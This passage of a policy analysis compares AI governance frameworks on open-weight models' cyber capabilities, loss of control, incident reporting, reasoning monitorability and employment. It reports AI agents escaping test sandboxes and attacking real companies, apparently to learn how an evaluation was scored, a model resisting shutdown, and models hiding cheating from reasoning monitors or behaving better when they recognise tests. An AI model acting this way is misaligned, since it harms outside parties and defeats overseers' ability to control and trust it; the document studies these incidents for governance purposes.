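AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities, giving each model five attempts at each task. A data analyst might manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. AISI also ran each model through The Last Ones ten times. CAISI made its own comparison for GLM-5.2.

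| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber capabilities | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
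| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | None given; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, better than it fits leading open models in general. AISI gives less weight to the network results because they come from fewer tests. The results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

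Estimates for general ability are similar. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, based on external data, and Epoch AI estimated a gap of about four months for May 2026. Epoch's 2024 estimate was a much wider range for individual tasks, so comparing the two Epoch estimates doesn't show exactly how much the gap has narrowed. AISI's cyber figures are better evidence of a trend, since its own tests of open models from 2025 had found a larger gap.

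The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts won't help with a step that V4-Pro can never do, but for an attack that it completes occasionally, 70 attempts may be more useful than one with Opus.

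### What a lag of months means for a regulator

UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since UK AISI began testing. If the gap of four to seven months held, a comparable model would have become available for anyone to download between August and November.

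That is enough time to patch important systems and warn hospitals and utilities, but probably not to pass a law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it, not counting its time in the legislature. A government that wants testing before open releases needs the legal power in place before a closed model shows why testing is necessary.

The gap is less reliable as a forecast. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps, and K3 was still well behind the strongest closed models in July. The gap may also depend partly on closed developers' decisions. If Chinese companies have been catching up through distillation, as American officials claim, a closed model that only a few trusted partners can use should be harder to copy, and the gap could widen. If they have mostly improved their own training methods, restricting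 access would affect the gap less.

The tests may also understate what attackers gain from an open release. For the K3 assessment, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary criminal's alternative to K3 is therefore more restricted than the American models in the test. For some attacks, an open model that trails by six months may be the most useful one the criminal can get.

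Not everyone who can download a model can run it. At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them. A lone attacker would probably have to rent the hardware or find a careless hosting company, either of which leaves some trace. Getting the hardware is much less of an obstacle for a state or an organised criminal group.

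Regulators also can't use the cyber results to judge how far open models trail in biology, where developers may have filtered the training data and a model's advice still has to work in a laboratory. AISI says its findings don't extend to other capabilities.

### China's tests of coding models

China's state-affiliated researchers also test open models. The largest published evaluation is CAICT's 2025 test of 15 open-source coding models. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT tested for misuse and for malfunctions such as faulty code. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable.

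The most worrying results came from requests in ordinary language. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. These figures aren't comparable with K3's ExploitBench scores, because CAICT largely measured how easily non-experts could get dangerous code from a model, while ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in a difficult attack.

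Another Chinese test, PACEbench, addresses the main weakness of The Last Ones, its lack of defences. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it so that models face several computers, uncertain targets and real security tools. None of the seven frontier models tested got past defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. But those models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the conclusion is weak evidence about K3.

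CAICT's results probably influence developers mainly through standards and voluntary commitments. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, plays a central role in national AI standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments. It isn't a regulator, so a high-risk rating doesn't by itself stop a company from publishing a model. CAICT notes that Chinese evaluations focus more than foreign ones on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. If the ministries made a safety test a condition of an export licence for weights, CAICT would be an obvious candidate to run it. It would then have to test models before their release and decide which results were bad enough to refuse a licence.

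## Loss of human control: definitions, required controls and incident reports

Government cyber tests measure what a model can do when told to attack a target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company outside their test. Most frameworks treat this kind of danger as loss of control, but they use the phrase for several problems. Which problem they mean affects who should act, especially when anyone can download the model.

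### Three problems with one name

In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the law scholar Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control of AI. Under the definition he proposes, people have lost control of a system if it doesn't pursue the goals they intended, or if they can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

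These two problems can happen separately. A company's purchasing agent might ignore its spending limit even though a manager could switch it off in seconds. Another agent might follow its instructions but run under a former employee's account, so that nobody at the company knows how to stop it. The first agent needs better training or tighter permissions, while the second needs an off switch and someone responsible for using it.

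Framework 2.0 also uses the phrase for weapons knowledge reaching terrorists. In that case the AI system may be doing what its user wants, but the state has lost control of who can get the technology. China's commerce ministry mixed these meanings when it gave human control as a reason for its proposed export licences, which can limit where a model goes but don't help anyone switch it off.

| Text | What it describes | Main concern |
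|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0, risk of AI escaping human control | AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | A system acting against its operators |
| Framework 2.0, weapons risk | Extremists gain knowledge that existing controls had kept from them | A state losing control of a technology's spread |
| Framework 2.0, appendix on trustworthy AI | People keep the final decision at critical stages | An operator unable to stop a system |
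| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | An operator unable to stop a system, including because it resists |
| California's SB 53 | A model evades the control of its developer or user | A system acting against its operators |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Agents act less predictably, so people need meaningful control over them | An operator unable to stop a system |
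| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People oversee AI in high-impact uses | An operator unable to stop a system |

Framework 2.0 has the most dramatic description, in which AI might become self-aware after a sudden leap in intelligence and end up "competing with humanity for control". Self-awareness is a poor warning sign because there is no agreed test for it and a system can do a lot of damage without it. The appendix is more useful because an inspector could check whether a person really makes the final decision. In China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls the framework's new emphasis on human control a "major leap" from simply preventing risks.

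The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Its definition is clear enough for a model on one company's servers, but read literally, it also covers every open-weight model from the moment of upload, since nobody can shut down all the copies. The Code allows open releases, so this can't be the intended meaning. It makes more sense to ask whether the people running each copy can control it.

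Under California law, a model's evasion of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to death or damage on the same scale that the law requires for weapons misuse. Publishing a model's weights isn't evasion, because the developer gives up control voluntarily. But the definition also covers evading a user's control, so it would still apply if a model escaped the control of a user who had downloaded it.

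Open release weakens states' and developers' control over a model, but its effect on the people who run the model is more mixed. A hospital with its own copy can switch it off without asking a supplier, and no company can suddenly change it. However, the hospital has to detect problems itself.

### Human decisions and emergency stops in China

Sheehan and Singer report that the appendix to Framework 2.0 puts loss of control at the top of its list. It calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", but it doesn't specify which stages are critical. In the earlier example of a hospital sorting patients by urgency, the obvious one is when a nurse or doctor accepts the model's ranking. That person works for the deployer, so this control can still work after an open release, although the developer can't make the hospital use it.

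Framework 2.0 also suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. A circuit breaker here is an automatic cut-off, unrelated to the training technique called circuit breaking. For example, a deployer might set one to disconnect an agent that contacts more than 20 unfamiliar servers in a minute. With a one-click control, a person decides whether to cut the system off.

Either kind of stop should work from outside the model. In its January 2026 report on safety governance, CAICT cites experiments by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. If stop commands failed independently at that rate, a company that issued 50 of them would have about a 97% chance of at least one failure:

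1 − 0.93^50 ≈ 0.97

The experiment was artificial and o3 is an old model, so the result isn't a forecast. But it is a good reason to stop an agent by cutting off its power or network access, or by revoking its passwords, instead of relying on the model to stop when asked. The operator also needs to be able to stop anything the agent has started elsewhere, such as a program on a rented server.

Shutting down one copy of an open-weight model doesn't stop the others, so a government would have to find everyone running the model. Cloud companies can switch off the machines they rent out, but they may not know which model a customer is running, and they probably won't intervene until someone complains. A person who runs a copy at home can stop it at any time, but may be the one who told it to cause harm.

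CAICT points out that well-intentioned companies building on open-source models often know little about the upstream data and design. They can add guardrails afterwards, but they can't effectively prevent risks that are already in the model. They can also lose control of the model to someone else. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a popular tool for running models privately, whose default settings left some private DeepSeek installations open to outsiders without authentication.

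Li's study suggests borrowing two tests from international law for describing control. "Overall control" of an armed group means organising, coordinating or planning its actions as well as funding or equipping it, while "effective control" requires direct orders for particular acts. By these tests, a developer keeps little control after publishing weights, because it has equipped everyone who runs a copy but doesn't plan what they do or give them orders. A deployer that chooses an agent's tasks and tools comes much closer to overall control, even if it doesn't approve each action.

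*AI Safety in China #24* reports that the legal scholar Zhou Hui wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of certain high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions. He argues that this should follow a comprehensive AI law, but admits there is no consensus on whether China needs such a law. For an open-weight model, the power to suspend would be useful mainly before release.

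### Risk assessment in Europe and oversight elsewhere

The EU relies more on assessing the model before an incident occurs. In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, Gil Gasiola (2025) explains that providers compare each systemic risk with acceptance criteria they set in advance, and add safeguards until the model meets them. They must also monitor the model before and after release and allow outside evaluators to test it, which he describes as controversial.

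Acceptance criteria are harder to write for loss of control than for weapons misuse. Testers assessing weapons misuse mostly need to know what a model can do, but for loss of control they also need to know what it tends to do without being asked, which tests may not show reliably. CAICT cites research in which reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely when they recognised a test. A model could therefore meet the criteria in testing but behave less safely in ordinary use.

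Publishing the weights helps a little here, because outside researchers can keep testing the model for years in conditions the developer never considered. If they find something alarming, they can warn the model's users, who still have to decide whether to stop using it.

The Code lets providers choose their safeguards. Its suggestions include giving people access in stages, offering tools that help others manage the risks, and identifying AI agents so that their actions can be traced. A developer could publish monitoring software alongside its weights, and a careful deployer would probably use it, but anyone else could download the weights and run the model without it.

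A separate part of the AI Act covers AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring. The people overseeing these systems must be able to halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. This requirement applies to the finished system, so a company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model must provide a way to stop it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

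California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. This is sensible, because a model can cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. But no similar duties apply to a company that downloads the finished model.

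Singapore has written voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls for meaningful human control but acknowledges that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale. An agent that takes an action every two seconds would keep 15 reviewers busy if each action took 30 seconds to review. The framework therefore recommends human approval at important points, such as before an agent makes a payment or deletes data, together with limits on the tools and information it can use.

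South Korea's law requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to arrange human oversight. It also requires developers of models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The oversight duty works better for open-weight models because it applies to the business that offers the service, regardless of who trained the model.

| Control | Who operates it after a stranger downloads the weights | Does it still work? |
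|---|---|---|
| Human approval of critical decisions | The deployer | Yes, if the deployer sets it up |
| Circuit breaker or one-click stop | The deployer or its host | Yes, for one copy |
| Limits on an agent's tools and permissions | The deployer | Yes, for one copy |
| Safety assessment and acceptance criteria | The developer, before release | Less reliable once someone modifies the model |
| Monitoring for signs of misbehaviour | The deployer or its host | Yes, if someone keeps the logs and reads them |
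| Developer's incident report | The developer, if it finds out | Rarely |

### When a developer has to report an incident

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code sets more precise deadlines, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved in the incident.

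| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, providers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and make it easy for modifiers, deployers and users to report them. The developer of an open-weight model may have no other sources of information about incidents.

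California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's deadline will be 72 hours once its law takes effect.

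Framework 2.0 recommends monitoring and emergency response but can't impose a duty to report. Separate, binding rules in force in China since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Because these rules apply to whoever runs the affected network, they could cover an attack by an open-weight model even if the model's developer knew nothing about the attack. They probably wouldn't cover a model that behaved dangerously without harming a network.

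### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

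METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. The agents acted against their operators, but this looks very different from the self-aware AI competing for power that Framework 2.0 describes. They were pursuing something close to their assigned goal in a way that OpenAI hadn't authorised. OpenAI also had a supervision problem, because it didn't identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

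OpenAI has signed the EU Code, which covers a model's whole life, including testing. A cyberattack on a company should count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report was probably due by 25 July, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The AI Office had also promised signatories a year of leniency, during which, according to Gil Gasiola, it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith. So OpenAI would have faced little immediate pressure over a late report.

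California's law covers the incident less clearly. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage appears to have been far below the law's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the agents' behaviour met the law's test for deception. Whether it did is arguable, even though this is one of the clearest cases so far of AI agents escaping their developer's control.

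The public still learned a good deal, because OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own findings. But California keeps official reports confidential and will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed the break-ins on misconfigured tests.

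Under that explanation, the people who set up the tests are partly at fault for these incidents. A model that attacks a real target during a cyber test may be doing the kind of task it was given, but against a system it should not have been able to reach. Better training might make a model check its environment more carefully, but properly isolating the test from real systems is the more dependable remedy.

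Under the EU Code, Anthropic had the same five-day deadline as OpenAI for any sufficiently serious breach. Anthropic may have learned of an April attack later, so it didn't necessarily have to report it that month. California's law again seems a poor fit. Anthropic told the public about all three cases at once, and disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access. The company stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It could do this only because it had not released the models' weights.

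### Kimi K3 and the UK test environment

The Kimi K3 incident is the only one of the three that involves an open-weight model. On 6 August, the American security company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped a cyber-testing environment developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet and that it didn't break into any third party's systems.

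The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) says that Frontier Security blamed insufficient cyber controls in the model. Neither Moonshot nor the institute commented immediately. The test environment was misconfigured, so it is hard to know how much K3 itself contributed to the escape. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* adds that the researchers expected other strong reasoning models with similar access to escape the same way. This suggests that fixing the environment was more urgent than changing the model, and Moonshot could no longer change every copy anyway.

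None of the frameworks would clearly have required a report of this incident, which became public because a private company decided to disclose it. The EU's rules apply to incidents that cause serious harm, and this one apparently caused none. K3 was trained with less compute than the threshold in California's law, New York's law wasn't in force, and the UK has no statute for such models.

This gap is worth closing. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they show what might cause the next accident. K3's escape was a useful near miss, particularly for the many organisations that test models in similar environments. Governments could build on the common format for reporting AI incidents that the OECD published in February 2025. They would need to extend the reporting duty to hosts and testing organisations, since a developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

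The Hugging Face case would have been much harder to investigate with an open-weight model. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done and could stop them. If unknown users had been running K3 on rented machines, investigators would have had to find the host first, and the host might not have kept logs. K3 was less capable than the best closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's July tests, but a less capable agent can still do damage if nobody is monitoring it.

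### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models seemed easier to monitor because a person or another model can read their intermediate steps and look for signs of trouble. For example, an agent might run an ordinary-looking command after writing that it was doing so to avoid a test. A monitor that checked only the command would probably allow it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's written reasoning could help people detect harmful plans. Today's models often need to write out steps to solve a difficult problem, so if a harmful plan is also difficult, some of it should appear in the text. The researchers warned that this way of monitoring models could easily be lost.

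*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes an OpenAI experiment that supports both points. The researchers studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training for reasoning about cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, it kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its reasoning. Developers therefore have to avoid the obvious response of penalising such reasoning during training.

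Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Reasoning that shows no sign of bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a model behaved well. But the figures may understate how much of a complicated plan a monitor would see, because using a hint is easy and takes little written reasoning.

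In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. This is worrying, though it doesn't make monitoring useless. Training that rewards only the final result can make reasoning less readable, because nothing keeps the intermediate steps in clear language. A more capable model may also need to write down less to solve the same problem. In either case, monitors would have to rely more on the model's actions, which were less useful evidence in the earlier OpenAI experiment.

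The frameworks have barely begun to address whether a model's reasoning can be read. The EU Code mentions transparency into reasoning as an emerging safeguard that providers could use, but doesn't require it. CAICT's report describes two monitors, one for the reasoning and one for the output, which should catch some cases that either would miss alone. A useful rule would require developers to test how readable a model's reasoning is and publish the result, so that a drop between versions was visible before people came to depend on it.

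Open-weight models have an advantage here because anyone running one can usually see its full reasoning, while companies often show their customers only a summary of a closed model's reasoning. A bank that runs an open model could keep every reasoning step and have another model check it. But anyone who trains the model further could make its reasoning less readable, even by accident, and a malicious user has no reason to check it.

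### How much priority officials give it

In a separate report in November 2025, CAICT ranked governance problems by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. *AI Safety in China #24* explains that loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence ranked as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely, though less severe. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

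This reasoning makes sense for a self-aware superintelligence, but it groups events with very different probabilities. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a company doesn't need general intelligence, and by August 2026 this had happened several times. By CAICT's criteria, such breaches now look likely and technically mature, with moderate harm so far, so they should probably rank at least as high as data leaks. CAICT published its ranking before the incidents and may have changed its view.

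Other Chinese institutions have treated the extreme risks as more urgent. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an event organised by the CAC, published a report in November 2025 that discusses losing control of AI as it approaches superintelligence. It proposes international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. But official summaries of the conference's main sessions didn't mention AI safety, which suggests the subject interested the experts more than the politicians. Xi Jinping himself raised loss of control in his speech the following July.

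The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses loss of control in more depth. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations worked on it, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). The report concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a lasting escape from everyone's control, but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The experts disagree widely about how likely a lasting loss of control is. Some think it is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to justify serious preparation because the consequences could include human extinction.

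The EU avoids having to settle that disagreement by requiring signatories of its Code to assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, however unlikely they think it is. This seems sensible for a risk whose probability nobody can measure well, and it costs little compared with training such a model. Researchers in China and the West also share some of the work. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out research priorities for AI safety, lists participants from CAICT, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as well as from Anthropic and the University of Oxford.

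## Effects on employment: what the frameworks say and what they require

Framework 2.0 lists job loss alongside weapons misuse and loss of control, but a company can replace half its staff with a model that works exactly as its developer intended. Workers' protection therefore comes mostly from labour law and rules on how employers use AI, which apply whether or not a model's weights are public.

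### What the Chinese framework says about jobs

Version 1.0 dealt with employment in one sentence, under ethical risks. According to TC260's English text, AI may challenge the social order by "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education." The reference to views on employment is vague, and the sentence doesn't mention job losses.

Framework 2.0 keeps a version of that sentence and adds a much blunter passage among its derivative risks. In the translation Jiang quotes, capital, technology and data become more important and the value of labour falls, leading to "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". Sheehan and Singer quote a slightly different translation, in which labour loses value "as a production factor". A production factor is an input to the economy, and Chinese policy documents count data as one, alongside land, labour, capital and technology.

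The passage claims that employers will need fewer people for traditional work and that labour will matter less compared with capital, which would probably reduce workers' share of income. The second claim could be true without the first if, for example, a company kept all its staff but spent most of its new revenue on computing.

Economists are less sure about AI's effects on employment than the frameworks' drafters are. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li and Wang, 2026), a Peking University review of research on AI and inequality, describes several forces that affect how income is split between capital and labour. Automation replaces some tasks, but AI can also make people better at others and create new ones. Under the Baumol effect, automated work becomes cheap and spending shifts towards work that still needs people, such as nursing. Li and Wang find that the outcome depends on whether companies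 adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces, workers' skills, how companies reorganise, and the institutions around them.

Framework 2.0's method of pairing risks with technical countermeasures doesn't suit job losses. A developer can filter training data or add an off switch, but can't design a model to control how many people an employer keeps. Version 1.0 had the same problem. Its two countermeasures for ethical risks dealt with discrimination and with emergency controls for AI in important sectors, neither of which would prevent layoffs.

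Framework 2.0 is voluntary, so its passage on labour creates no duty for any company and is better read as a request for officials to watch the problem. The State Council's "AI+" plan, published three weeks earlier, had already called for assessments of AI's risks to employment. It also aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027, so the government is encouraging the change it wants to monitor.

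In January 2026, China's labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and jobs. Some of the help workers need has little to do with AI policy. Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment* recommends improving the welfare system and reforming household registration, which links many public services to a person's official home town. A migrant who loses a job in Shenzhen may have more trouble getting support there than a registered resident.

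### Chinese rulings on dismissal after automation

Chinese labour law already limits what an employer can do. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes a dispute in Hangzhou over the dismissal of a quality assurance supervisor, whom the court named only as Zhou. He joined a technology company in November 2022 and checked AI models' output, filtering out illegal content and private information. Language models later took over the work. The company offered him a lower position and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

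Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company then sued in a district court and lost. It also lost its appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in late April 2026.

The main question was whether replacing a worker with AI is a "major change in the objective circumstances". Under China's Labor Contract Law, such a change can let an employer end a contract it can no longer carry out. The court said the phrase normally covers events such as a relocation or merger, and that the company hadn't shown that the contract was impossible to carry out. It also found the alternative job unreasonable because of the pay cut. Offering a similar job at similar pay might therefore have led to a different result.

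An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached much the same conclusion about a worker who collected map data. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the panel considered the switch to AI a business choice, since nothing outside the company's control had forced it. By dismissing the worker, the company had made him bear the consequences of that choice. Beijing's labour bureau published the case in December 2025.

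Neither ruling bans automation, and the Hangzhou case shows that they only weakly deter it. The compensation offered to Zhou was already slightly more than his annual salary. Even if the final award had been twice that amount, the company would have recovered it in about two years by not paying his wages, ignoring the cost of the AI. The rulings make replacing a worker more expensive and give the worker more of the savings.

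They also have limited authority. Courts and labour bureaus publish "typical cases" to guide later decisions, but these don't bind Chinese judges. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reports that the growing number of AI disputes has led to calls for a comprehensive law, and that the State Council said in May it was working on legislation. Workers remain anxious, which Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, connects to a weak economy and pressure from China's leaders to adopt AI.

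### Europe and California regulate decisions about workers

The EU's AI Act also focuses on particular decisions, classing AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or assign tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. These rules now take effect on 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system.

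In a call centre with 200 staff, software that ranks them and suggests whom to dismiss would be high-risk, so the employer would have to tell them about it. A chatbot that answers customers so well that the company closes the call centre would not be high-risk under the employment rules, although far more people would lose their jobs. Other EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, whatever the cause, but it doesn't forbid the redundancies.

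Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and a dismissal would normally qualify.

California adopted a similar principle in September 2026, when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless software. The effect of such a ban depends on what counts as a human decision. Unless the law requires a manager to review the evidence and have the authority to disagree, an employer can comply by having the manager sign off on the AI's recommendations. A manager who approves 300 dismissals in an hour spends 12 seconds on each, which is too little time to review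 the evidence.

These laws work equally well for open and closed models. An employer that fine-tunes a downloaded model to rank its staff is as easy to find as one that buys a finished product. A court can order either employer to reinstate or compensate a worker, even if the model's developer doesn't know about the case.

### Counting layoffs

The alternative is to measure what happens to employment overall. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the US Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many they were retraining, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

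New York State tried a much simpler version in March 2025, when it added a box to its mass-layoff notice form asking whether automation was a reason. Hundreds of companies filed the form in the next few months, and none ticked the box. AI may not have caused any of the layoffs, but employers also had a reason to leave the box blank, since ticking it might bring bad publicity. The bias can also go the other way, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient.

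Rules on individual decisions could make employers less honest in these reports. Zhou's employer lost partly because it openly gave AI as the reason for his dismissal. Other Chinese companies have probably learned to give a different reason. A government that wants accurate figures might do better to ask employers separately about staff numbers and AI use, and leave researchers to work out how the two are connected.

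### Evidence on young workers

The best-known evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not describe a general collapse in employment. The first version of the study, a year earlier, found a relative decline of 13% using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company.

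In September 2026, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This can be true even if openings in highly exposed jobs have fallen. Suppose that 100,000 people graduate, 20,000 of them would normally enter highly exposed jobs, and employers cut those openings by 19%, or 3,800 jobs. If three-quarters of the people affected find other work, 950 are left unemployed, which adds less than one percentage point to graduate unemployment. People who go back to university or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden crisis, but it doesn't capture graduates who wanted to be programmers and now work in shops.

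It is also uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI. Jobs that AI can do are usually done on a computer, so most of them can also be done from home. Junior staff learn a lot from the people sitting next to them, so a company whose experienced employees work remotely may find beginners less worth hiring. It may also hire remote workers in countries with lower wages. Either could reduce hiring of young people in these occupations even without AI.

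The Stanford team tested the remote-work explanation in the first version of their study by leaving out jobs suitable for remote work, and the pattern remained. Remote work is therefore less convincing as the whole explanation, though it could still account for part of the gap. Comparing companies that have adopted AI with similar ones that haven't should help more. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) and found that junior employment fell at American companies that adopted generative AI, relative to those that didn't, mainly because the adopters slowed their hiring. But early adopters may differ in other ways. For example, they may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

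Chinese evidence also points to changes in hiring. Liu, Zhang and Tian, in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, studied online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024. When a company's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the share of its vacancies for flexible workers, such as temporary staff, rose by 1.13 percentage points. For a company with 1,000 vacancies, that is about 11 jobs. Companies advertised fewer full-time jobs for people with little experience and modest qualifications, and more flexible jobs for people with similar backgrounds. The researchers attribute this shift to AI simplifying some tasks enough for a cheaper flexible worker to do them with its help.

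Much of this period came before ChatGPT, so the study mostly measures older kinds of AI. Exposure also estimates only what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer uses it. Li and Wang therefore call for better measures of adoption and more research on young people and entry-level jobs.

### What each approach can establish

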